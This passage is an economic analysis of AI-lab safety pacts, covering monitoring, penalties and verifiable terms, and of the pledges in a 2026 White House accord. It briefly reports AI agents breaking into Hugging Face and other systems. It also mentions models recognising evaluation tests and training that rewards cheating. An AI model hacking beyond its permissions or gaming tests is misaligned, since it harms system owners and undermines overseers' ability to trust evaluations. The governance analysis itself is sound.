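This assumes that the labs apply the same rule every quarter. That simplification has some support: Levin (2003) shows in *Relational Incentive Contracts* that the best self-enforced contracts can often take a simple form that stays the same over time.

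The table uses $d = 0.9$ and $v = 10$.

| What rivals see of a breach | $p$ | $q$ | Largest gain the term withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| A clear signal | 0.9 | 0.02 | about 67 |
| A noisy signal | 0.6 | 0.1 | about 24 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row shows a private fact. If rivals can't tell a breach from compliance, the pact is equally likely to collapse either way, so $p = q$ and the term doesn't deter cheating. Making the pact more valuable doesn't help, because cheating doesn't make Lab B any more likely to lose that value.

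In this example, reducing false alarms raises the limit more than improving detection does. Starting from the noisy signal, raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the limit from 24 to 38. Cutting $q$ from 0.1 to 0.02 instead lifts it to 44, because the pact lasts longer and Lab B has more to lose. With a 10% chance of a false alarm each quarter, a pact that nobody breaks lasts only ten quarters on average.

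The value of $p$ also depends on the size of the breach. If an audit of compute shares is accurate to within six points, a lab far above its cap is almost certain to get caught. A lab three points over looks much like an honest one, so $p$ is close to $q$ for that breach. A cap enforced this way can therefore prevent large breaches and still leave every lab slightly over it.

### Why honest labs would have to punish each other

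The standard model of cooperation under a noisy signal comes from research on price-fixing. In Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), cartel members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm overproduced or because demand was weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resumes the cartel.

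No firm in this model ever cheats, but price wars still happen when demand is low, and the firms know that low demand is the cause. They go through with the price war because if a low price had no consequences, each firm would do better to overproduce the rest of the time, and the arrangement would unravel. In one of Green and Porter's examples, firms get weekly price data and have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each week, which produces about one ten-week price war a year. Green and Porter say these figures are close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

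Labs in a pact would face the same awkward duty. Suppose Lab A sees a jump in Lab B's benchmark scores, thinks the most likely explanation is a clever new algorithm, and would lose a lot if the pact ended. Lab A then has a strong reason to ignore the jump. But if Lab B expects Lab A to ignore such jumps, $p$ falls towards zero and so does the limit on $g$.

A temporary suspension is easier to carry out than a permanent end to the pact. If the labs with the noisy signal suspended their pact for four quarters after an alarm, Lab B would lose about 34% of the pact's value each time instead of all of it. The pact would then be worth about 76 to Lab B, up from 53, but it would hold only against gains from cheating of up to about 12. Suspension is therefore the better choice if the temptation to cheat is small. Green and Porter also mention that firms could tie the length of a price war to how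 far the price fell, and labs could similarly tie the length of a suspension to the strength of the evidence.

Labs could also reduce the temptation to cheat by agreeing to milder terms. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel of this type produces more than a monopolist would, because a milder agreement takes fewer or shorter price wars to maintain. A pact that requires a modest slowdown may likewise do more good than a strict one that collapses after a year.

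### When a decider can impose a penalty

An enforceable term works through a penalty $F$. Let $a$ be the chance that the decider finds Lab B in breach when it is guilty, and $b$ the chance when it is innocent. Lab B expects to pay $aF$ if it breaks the term and $bF$ if it keeps it, so it keeps the term if

$$g \leq (a-b)F.$$

If $g = 100$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.05$, then $F$ must be at least $100/0.55$, or about 182. With the numbers used above, a self-enforcing term could not deter a gain of 100 even if rivals saw everything, because the pact is worth too little.

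The chance $a$ depends on someone finding evidence of the breach, bringing it to the decider and convincing the decider. If an auditor finds 80% of breaches and the decider upholds 75% of those findings, $a$ is 60%. Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, complain that many economic models skip this problem by assuming that courts can enforce some provisions at no cost and others not at all. Real legal penalties fall between these extremes, and reputation adds to their effect.

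Using a very large fine to make up for weak evidence would burden honest labs. With $b = 0.05$ and $F = 182$, an honest lab expects to lose about 9 units a quarter to mistaken rulings, when the pact is worth only 10 to it. Better evidence reduces both the fine needed and the honest lab's expected loss. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.01$, a fine of 112 is enough, and an honest lab expects to lose about 1 unit a quarter.

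A stricter standard of proof can help too, even though more guilty labs go unpunished. Suppose it lowers $a$ from 0.6 to 0.4 and $b$ from 0.05 to 0.01. The penalty has to rise to 256, but an honest lab's expected loss falls from about 9 to 2.6. The labs could also have the decider pass fines on to the other members. If the labs are alike and honest, each would then receive about as much in mistaken fines as it pays.

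A fine also has the advantage of falling on only one lab. In Green and Porter's cartel, the other firms can't single out a suspect for punishment, so every firm suffers in a price war. Labs that end a pact over one member's breach have the same problem, and they also lose the pact's safety benefits.

### Late news, decisive leads and unpaid fines

Both formulas assume that the penalty arrives promptly. Suppose instead that evidence of a breach takes four extra quarters to reach the other labs. The loss is then a year further off, and a false alarm may have ended the pact by that time anyway. Both effects shrink the cost of the breach by a factor of $d(1-q)$ for each quarter of delay. With the noisy signal, the largest gain the term withstands drops from 24 to

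$$23.7 \times (0.9 \times 0.9)^4 \approx 10.$$

Once Lab B has cheated, it also has less to lose by cheating again before the news gets out, because the pact may be about to end. Delay weakens fines too. If Lab B can delay a fine of 182 in court for two years, then at $d = 0.9$ per quarter it deters Lab B only as much as an immediate fine of 78.

Labs shouldn't always act on each piece of evidence as soon as it arrives, though. Suppose that every quarter brings an alarm with probability 60% if Lab B is cheating and 10% if it isn't. If one alarm ends the pact, a pact with no cheating has a 34% chance of collapsing within a year. If the labs end it only after two alarms in four quarters, that chance falls to 5%, and they still catch a lab that cheats all year 82% of the time. But a lab that cheats for a single quarter then has only a 17% chance of setting off a collapse. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom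 (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, find that faster reporting is equivalent to more patience when monitoring is perfect, but not when it is imperfect.

A breach that wins a decisive lead is much harder to deter. Suppose winning the race for more capable AI would be worth 1,000 to Lab B, and breaking the pact would give it a 10% chance of winning. The expected gain is 100, more than the 90 that a self-enforcing term can withstand at best. If Lab B were sure to win, a decider with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.05$ would need to impose a penalty of over 1,800. A lab that far ahead would gain little from its rivals' future cooperation, and it might be powerful enough to ignore the decider.

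The same danger can appear gradually if the labs come to believe that the race will soon end, because they then give less weight to later quarters. With the noisy signal, lowering $d$ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the largest gain the term can withstand from 24 to about 4.5. Pacts would therefore become weakest just as the labs approached the most dangerous systems. Green and Porter say that their model suits an industry that is stable over time, and frontier AI is far from stable.

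The condition also has to hold for every lab, because one defection is enough to end cooperation. A leading lab may gain more than the others from a breach or value the pact less. If the pact is worth only 4 a quarter to Lab B instead of 10, the limit falls from 24 to 9.5. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, similarly conclude that collusion is easier when firms are alike, in cartels whose members monitor each other using only their own private sales and prices.

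Finally, a penalty deters only as far as someone can collect it. If a decider announces a fine of 182 but can recover only 50, the term deters only violations that gain Lab B up to 27.5. Suppose no court can enforce the fine, so Lab B pays only to stay in the pact. A pact that never collapsed by mistake would be worth $10/(1-0.9) = 100$ to Lab B, or 90 from next quarter on, so Lab B would refuse to pay more than 90. This is an example of Levin's general point that self-enforcement limits the payments parties can credibly promise.

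Even so, fines that labs pay voluntarily can work better than ending the pact. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.05$ and a fine of 90 paid to the other labs, the term holds if a lab would gain no more than about 50 by breaking it. If the labs instead ended the pact on the same evidence, that limit would be 34.

In Tirole's example of a research contract, the researchers have no money, so the client can't fine them for failing and has to reward success instead. Frontier labs have plenty of money, but the decider may be unable to collect it. To avoid this problem, each lab could lodge a deposit with the decider at the start and get it back, with interest, as long as it complied. The deposit would have to be as large as the penalty, which labs might find hard to accept because they need the cash.

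### Which terms the facts can carry

A self-enforcing term therefore needs a fact that makes $p$ much larger than $q$, and an enforceable term needs a fact that makes $a$ much larger than $b$. The table applies these requirements to 13 facts about Lab B. "Rivals" means that the other labs can respond to a breach themselves, and "decider" means that someone can prove the breach.

| Fact about Lab B | Group | Term it can support | Who can respond | Main weakness |
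|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Observable and verifiable | No public release before an agreed date | Rivals, decider | Lab B can use the model internally in the meantime |
| Behaviour of public models | Observable; verifiable if Lab B keeps the model available | Public models refuse listed requests | Rivals, decider | Lab B can train the model on the list |
| Published safety policy | Observable and verifiable | Publish a policy on listed topics by a set date | Rivals, decider | The policy may be loose, or Lab B may ignore it |
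| Incident reports | Verifiable, but rivals can't see them | Report listed incidents to an agency that may confirm receipt | Decider | A lab that looks less finds fewer incidents |
| Chip totals | Roughly observable; verifiable by audit | A ceiling on total computing power | Decider; rivals for large breaches | Hidden or rented chips |
| Size of a training run | Private; verifiable from complete compute logs | A cap on operations per run | Decider | Better algorithms get more from the same cap |
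| Compute shares | Private; verifiable to within about six points | A large cut in capabilities work | Decider; rivals who trust the auditor | Small breaches and disputed categories |
| Completed outside testing | Verifiable; observable if the evaluator publishes | Agreed tests by an agreed evaluator before release | Decider, rivals | The tests may be poor |
| Internal evaluation results | Private; verifiable if the pact names the tests in advance | Run listed tests and lodge every result | Decider | The model may recognise the tests |
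| Pretraining loss | Private; verifiable if an outsider measures it | No model below an agreed loss | Decider | Reinforcement learning adds capability without lowering the loss |
| Models in internal use | Private; partly verifiable by embedded evaluators | Register each model before staff use it | Decider | Lab B may leave a model off the register |
| Training methods | Private | Access for an inspector, but no limit on the methods themselves | Decider, if Lab B refuses access | Trade secrets, and flaws that inspectors miss |
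| Intentions | Private | Notice before a change of plan | Decider, if notice is missing | Lab B can decide first and give notice later |

The facts that are easiest to prove tend to support the least ambitious terms. A term on release dates would be nearly perfect by the model's measures, with $p$ and $a$ close to one and $q$ and $b$ close to zero. But Lab B could comply and still use the new AI model to speed up its own research. A term requiring a published policy would do as well on these measures, but its weakness is more serious because publishing a policy doesn't oblige Lab B to test anything.

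The wording of a term also has to fit the accuracy of the evidence. Rivals can't use satellite images to enforce a cap on a single training run, because they would raise the alarm about as often for an honest lab as for one that cheats. A cap on Lab B's total computing power is more realistic, provided it leaves a wide margin for error.

A pact can make some private facts provable. If every lab must run the same list of internal evaluations and file all the results with an auditor, a missing result is itself a breach. No similar rule can make intentions provable, because managers can change their minds.

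### Facts that rivals can see but can't prove

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that the gap between seeing and proving matters less than this table implies, because a well-designed contract can often get the parties to report truthfully what they both know, and a court can then enforce the reports. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple example in which a good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, who is supposed to pay its true value. If the buyer reports 10, the seller may challenge the report. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 and is offered the good at 6. If the buyer refuses, a coin toss decides who keeps it. A buyer who lied would gain 8 by accepting and 7 on average from the toss, so the liar accepts and the seller collects the fine. An honest buyer would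 gain only 4 by accepting and 5 on average from the toss, so the honest buyer refuses and the seller has to pay a fine. Sellers should therefore challenge only lies, and buyers should tell the truth. The main reply, from the same paper, is that tiny doubts about what the other side knows can make the procedure fail. A seller who expects honesty may take a report of 10 as a sign that the seller's own information was wrong and let it pass, which makes lying profitable. Real people also retaliate against challenges. In a laboratory test of such a procedure, reported in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), buyers rejected 80% of the new offers, at great cost to both sides, and most pairs opted out when they could. A redesigned version in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) achieved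 high rates of truth-telling, so the idea may yet prove useful, but rival labs know much less about each other than a buyer and seller who have both inspected the same good.

### Replacing a private fact with a provable step

It is more practical for the labs to redraft the term so that it requires a document Lab B would have if it did what they want, and could not have otherwise.

Suppose the labs start with the term "no lab releases a model until it has tested the model adequately". A decider would struggle to rule on "adequately", so the labs could agree instead that Lab B may release a model no sooner than 30 days after an evaluator from an agreed list files a signed report. The report must identify the model and give the result of every test the pact names. The decider would then only have to check that the report is complete and compare two dates. If this change raises $a$ from 0.6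 to 0.95 and lowers $b$ from 0.05 to 0.01, the penalty needed to deter a gain of 100 falls from 182 to about 106.

That penalty deters Lab B from releasing a model without the report. It does nothing about bad testing that still produces a complete report, which was the labs' original concern. Every redraft of this kind gives something up:

| What the labs want | Private fact it depends on | Provable step | What they lose |
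|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate testing | Quality of the tests | A signed report on listed tests, 30 days before release | Dangers that nobody put on the list |
| Training that doesn't reward cheating | Training methods | An inspector examines a random sample of training environments, and Lab B fixes any flaws by a deadline | Flaws outside the sample, and flaws the inspector misses |
| No secret use of powerful models | Models in internal use | Lab B registers each model with an auditor before staff use it | Control over what staff do with a registered model |
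| A sincere slowdown | Intentions | A lower share of compute for capabilities work, and 90 days' notice before leaving the pact | Any effort beyond the minimum |

The notice period in the last row gives the other labs 90 days to prepare if Lab B changes its mind, but it doesn't make Lab B's promise sincere. The warning is useful as long as Lab B can't win a decisive lead in 90 days.

Labs would also have an incentive to do whatever produces the document most easily. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) shows how much this can matter with an example in which a worker can put effort into one of three projects. The manager sees which project the worker chooses, but a court sees only a signal that is more likely with some projects than with others.

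| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Joint gain | Chance of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 25% |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 6 | 100% |

Project 1 is best for the two of them together. Suppose the contract pays the worker a bonus $\rho$ whenever the signal appears. The worker prefers project 1 to project 2 only if

$$\frac{\rho}{2} - 11 \geq \frac{\rho}{4} - 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho \geq 40,$$

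and prefers it to project 3 only if

$$\frac{\rho}{2} - 11 \geq \rho - 22, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho \leq 22.$$

No bonus meets both conditions, so the worker never does the best project, even though the court makes no mistakes about the signal and the bonus can be any size. A modest bonus gets the worker to do the cheap project, and a large one gets the worker to do the project that is best at producing the signal.

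A pact that rewards test reports could go wrong in the same way. If the penalty for a missing report is small, Lab B might run the cheapest version of each test. If the penalty is very large, Lab B might spend heavily on making every report complete and on time, and neglect open-ended research into dangers that no report covers. The other labs would prefer Lab B to do that research, but they have nothing to base a fine on.

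Watson points out that almost all real contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement, and the example shows why that helps. Suppose the manager adds an informal promise of extra pay for project 1, which no court can enforce. Without the bonus, the promise has to be at least 11 to cover the worker's cost. With a bonus of 28, the worker would earn 3 from project 1 and 6 from either of the others, so an informal promise of 3 is enough. If the manager breaks the promise, they lose the extra joint gain of 2 in every later period. Assume that the manager would have received all of it. The manager then keeps a promise $x$ if

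$$x \leq \frac{2d}{1-d},$$

which requires $d$ to be at least 0.85 for a promise of 11 but only 0.6 for a promise of 3. The provable step therefore doesn't have to carry the whole agreement. It reduces the temptation that trust has to withstand, so the agreement can survive with less patient partners.

Labs could combine the two by requiring a test report in the pact and continuing to cooperate only with labs that test well. A lab that didn't provide a report would be fined, and if a lab repeatedly tested carelessly, the others would suspend the pact. But Lab A usually can't see how well Lab B tested its model, whereas Watson's manager can see which project the worker chose. So the evaluators would have to be free to publish their opinion of the tests as well as the results.

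## How do the pledges labs have already made fare?

The frontier labs have made many safety promises to each other, the public and the US government. For each promise, we can ask which fact determines whether a lab kept it, who can learn that fact, and who would rule on a dispute.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements.

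Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The layers are internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and a board committee that hears from all of these people. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Taken one by one, the accord contains seven commitments:

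| Commitment | Fact that decides it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Run "robust" controls that monitor models in training and use | How well the controls work | Private |
| Ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Whether a model broke in anywhere | Verifiable from computer logs, if somebody notices |
| Empower an internal team to check the controls | Whether the team exists and has real authority | Verifiable that it exists; its authority is private |
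| Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Whether the assessment took place | Verifiable; observable if the company announces it |
| Give oversight to an independent board committee | Whether the committee exists and receives the reports | Verifiable from board records |
| Fix any problems found | What the company found and what it did about it | Private |
| Meet regularly to update standards | Whether the companies met | Observable and verifiable |

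The meetings are the only item that rivals can check without an announcement or anyone's records, because they are in the room.

The commitment to robust controls matters most and is among the hardest to check. "Robust" has the same defect as "adequate testing", and outsiders usually learn how well a lab's controls work late, if at all. On the day OpenAI signed the accord, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A rival relying on OpenAI's public statements could not have known about those concerns.

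The promise about hacking is easier to prove because it concerns what models do. A break-in can leave traces on the victim's computers, which the lab doesn't control. This avoids the problem Bull and Watson describe, where the only party with the incriminating file has no reason to produce it. Read literally, though, the promise is so strict that a lab would break it if one model got into one system, however good the lab's controls were. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind shortly before they signed.

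### Who would rule on the accord?

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A moral obligation can work like a self-enforcing term only if the other companies would find out about a breach. Under the accord, the people who run and check the controls report to a committee of the company's own board. If Google's auditor found that Google's controls didn't work, Anthropic wouldn't learn of it through any of the four layers.

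The government body closest to the accord is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

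The FTC can act against deceptive practices whether or not the accord is law. It could bring a case if a lab falsely told its customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls. But the FTC's chairman now also helps run the task force that oversees the accord. That gives the chairman a good view of what the companies are doing, and possibly a reason to want the accord to look successful.

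A court can rule on break-ins whether or not a lab has promised anything. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs also argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents is not a defense.

The labs might also create their own arbiter. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. An AI body with similar powers could rule on most of the accord's commitments, though it would first have to define "robust".

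### What the December deadlines add

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

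The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January, Lab A can ask whether Lab B has hired an auditor, and the answer is yes or no. The roadmap is even easier to check because Lab B has to announce it publicly.

But a company could meet every deadline without doing much. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Lab B could sign a contract on New Year's Eve and let the auditor start in the summer. The accord also accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic might name METR, Accenture or an accounting firm, and each would look for different problems. If each company writes its own minimum standards, it can make them easier to meet by setting them low.

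The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording makes the deadline weaker than it looks, because a lab that misses it can say that it tried. Board minutes would show whether the committee had met, but they would be much less useful for showing whether the company had aimed to hold the meeting.

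### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to its own part of the first step, hosting evaluators whatever other labs did. Amodei presented the other two as steps that an industry or several governments would have to take together.

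METR has published an assessment from inside Anthropic, so rivals can see that the company has kept this promise at least in part. They can't easily see whether the access is as close to an employee's as Amodei described. Similarly, anyone can confirm that the evaluators at OpenAI exist, but only they and the lab know what they can access. A published statement from the evaluators about the limits on their work would resolve most of this uncertainty.

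Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But METR has less power than a bank supervisor, whose agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can investigate and publish, but somebody else would have to impose a penalty.

The second step includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". To make that a term, the labs would have to agree on how to measure progress and who does the checking. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is for the United States to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", a sensible qualification that leaves nothing a government could breach. The White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.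 Each side could tell whether the hotline existed, but not whether the other was reporting everything it should.

### The speed limit

In November Amodei proposed that the US government write into law five principles covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI building the next generation of AI, which then builds the one after that. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily.

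A speed limit requires a way to measure speed, and there are at least three candidate measures. One is the share of AI research that AI leads. At Anthropic, that share rose by an average of a little over four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate, a lab just under a limit could be 12 points over it when an auditor returned a quarter later. The figure also depends on how Anthropic decides whether AI "led" a piece of work.

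Another possible measure is how much AI has sped up research. This is closest to what Amodei is worried about, but METR's attempt to measure it relied on evidence with several plausible interpretations. The last measure, compute for capabilities work, is the easiest to audit, though a lab with better AI researchers could go faster on the same amount. An enforceable speed limit would therefore probably have to limit compute, with the other two measures used to judge when that limit needed changing.

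Anthropic's promise to delay its own next pretraining run by six weeks is simpler. An evaluator with access to the compute logs can see when the run starts, but needs Anthropic's original schedule to tell whether that is six weeks late. Lab B's delayed release has the same problem. METR's staff were already inside Anthropic in October, so they may have seen the schedule.

Rivals can't check it by testing the finished model either, because capability scores are too imprecise to reveal a six-week delay.

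### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a lab could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss.

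Whether a lab had kept such a limit would depend on two facts. The first, the model's loss, is private but verifiable if an outsider measures it, and it has familiar weaknesses as a measure of ability. Loss also compares a model's predictions with a text, not with a person, so somebody would have to decide what loss, say 0.70, is as far above human ability as AI should go for now. That is a judgement about danger rather than a measurement, so the labs would have to make it when they set the limit and not leave it to the decider.

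It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are "adequate." Labs could agree on a list of tests to pass, but the proposal is meant for AI more capable than any that exists, and nobody knows which tests will matter. A panel could instead rule case by case, but it would need the power to refuse approval, and its members would be under great pressure to grant it whenever a lab had a finished model waiting.

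Altman and Brockman also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A rival can't verify this intention, but the statement could still be useful. If OpenAI later trained a superintelligence without convincing safeguards, its own employees could quote the statement back to its leaders.

### Promises that depend on a rival

Some labs have policies that make their own conduct depend on what a competitor does. The clearest example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay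 more protective than the other developer.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It warns that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the new version, Anthropic would instead delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

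The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI pledges to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

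| Clause | What a rival can see | What depends on private judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | The other lab's release, how its public model behaves, and OpenAI's announcement | Whether the system is "high-risk" and its safeguards "comparable" |
| Google DeepMind may not adopt its protocols | Other labs' published policies | Whether those labs follow them, and how many is enough |
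| Anthropic delays if it leads and the risk is significant | Public models' scores | Whether Anthropic's leaders think it is ahead, counting internal models, and how they rate the risk |
| OpenAI stops competing with a safer project | Whether OpenAI is still competing | Which project is safety-conscious, and its chance of success |

A rival can see something relevant to each of these clauses, but never enough to decide whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI, for example, is still competing with Anthropic and Google. Somebody could argue that one of them already meets the charter's condition, and OpenAI could reply that their odds are below 50%, that their values are wrong or that OpenAI itself is closer. No document would settle the argument, so outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's behaviour whether the promise fell due years ago or has never fallen due.

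Clauses that let a lab *lower* its safeguards carry an additional danger, because rivals can test the safeguards on a public model but can't see most of the monitoring behind it. Suppose four labs have such clauses and each judges the latest release from the other three. If each of the 12 judgements has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, the chance of at least one mistake is

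$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

A lab that lowered its safeguards by mistake could then give a competitor valid grounds to invoke its own clause. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer should limit how far safeguards fall, and the requirement to announce the change gives the other lab a chance to correct the mistake.

California's SB 53 does little to limit the use of these clauses. The law requires a lab to follow its published framework, and a lab that uses a clause in that framework is still following it. To prove a violation, the state's attorney general would have to show that the lab had misjudged its competitor so badly that it hadn't really applied the clause at all.

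### Fifteen pledges, counted

Labs have made 15 promises so far. Seven are in the accord, two are the December deadlines for the roadmap and the minimum standards, two are Anthropic's embedded evaluators and its six-week delay, and four are the clauses about rivals. This count excludes the speed limit and Altman and Brockman's proposal because neither binds any lab yet.

| Who could establish whether the lab kept it | Number | Pledges |
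|---|---|---|
| Rivals and a decider | 4 | Regular meetings, roadmap, outside assessment (once announced), embedded evaluators |
| A decider with access to records | 4 | Internal team, board committee, minimum standards, no break-ins |
| Nobody, without relying on the lab's judgement or plans | 7 | Robust controls, fixing problems, six-week delay, four clauses about rivals |

Some of these are close calls. Anthropic's delay would move up a row if METR had seen the original schedule, and the internal team would move down if the question were whether the team had any power. But about half of the pledges are provable, which is more than one might expect from the phrase "morally binding".

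Seven of the eight provable pledges are about appointing people, writing documents or holding meetings, and the eighth is the promise about break-ins. The pledges that bear most directly on how safe the models are, or on when a lab would slow down, are nearly all in the bottom row. None of the 15 pledges names anyone outside the company who could impose a penalty for breaking it.

### Are unprovable pledges worth having?

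The companies' leaders think the accord is a first step. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the White House meeting that it is "a start", not "the only thing we will ever do". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. This has a precedent in safety frameworks, which several labs published voluntarily before California made them compulsory.

Amodei has a more detailed argument, which he calls the Race to the Top. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it happens out of sight. He also thinks customers and the media can sometimes have a similar influence.

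This argument is stronger for private facts than it first appears. A rival can't see whether Anthropic's controls are robust, but many of Anthropic's employees can. If they joined because of a promise and discover that the company is ignoring it, they can complain, leave or speak publicly. So a company can suffer for breaking a pledge even when rivals can't verify compliance, provided enough staff care about the pledge and know what is going on. Staff pressure works less well for a decision that only a few executives understand, such as whether a competitor's safeguards are "comparable". Amodei's evidence is also his own account of what happened after people changed jobs, and he runs the company it portrays most favorably.

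Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, takes the opposite view. He told NPR that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms is through legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race between developers. On this view, the accord doesn't make anyone safer and may make people think the problem has been dealt with.

The accord could also take the place of a law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball describes the accord, which Trump signed, as a stopgap for federal legislation that he still opposes. If that's right, the companies are offering the accord as a first step towards rules he doesn't want.

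Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause is the best evidence that a pledge can mislead. But critics can hold the change against the company only because it wrote the promise down and then published the new policy. Labs that never promised to pause have drawn less criticism over pausing, which gives other labs less reason to make such a promise.

The accord's first nine weeks give some support to Zuckerberg's view. It began with no dates, and by 3 December it had five. But the companies and the task force set dates for the parts that were already easiest to prove, and left "robust" as vague as before. That vagueness would matter less in a statute, because courts could work out over many cases what "robust controls" requires, as they have with "good faith". No court interprets the accord, so for now each company decides for itself what the words mean.
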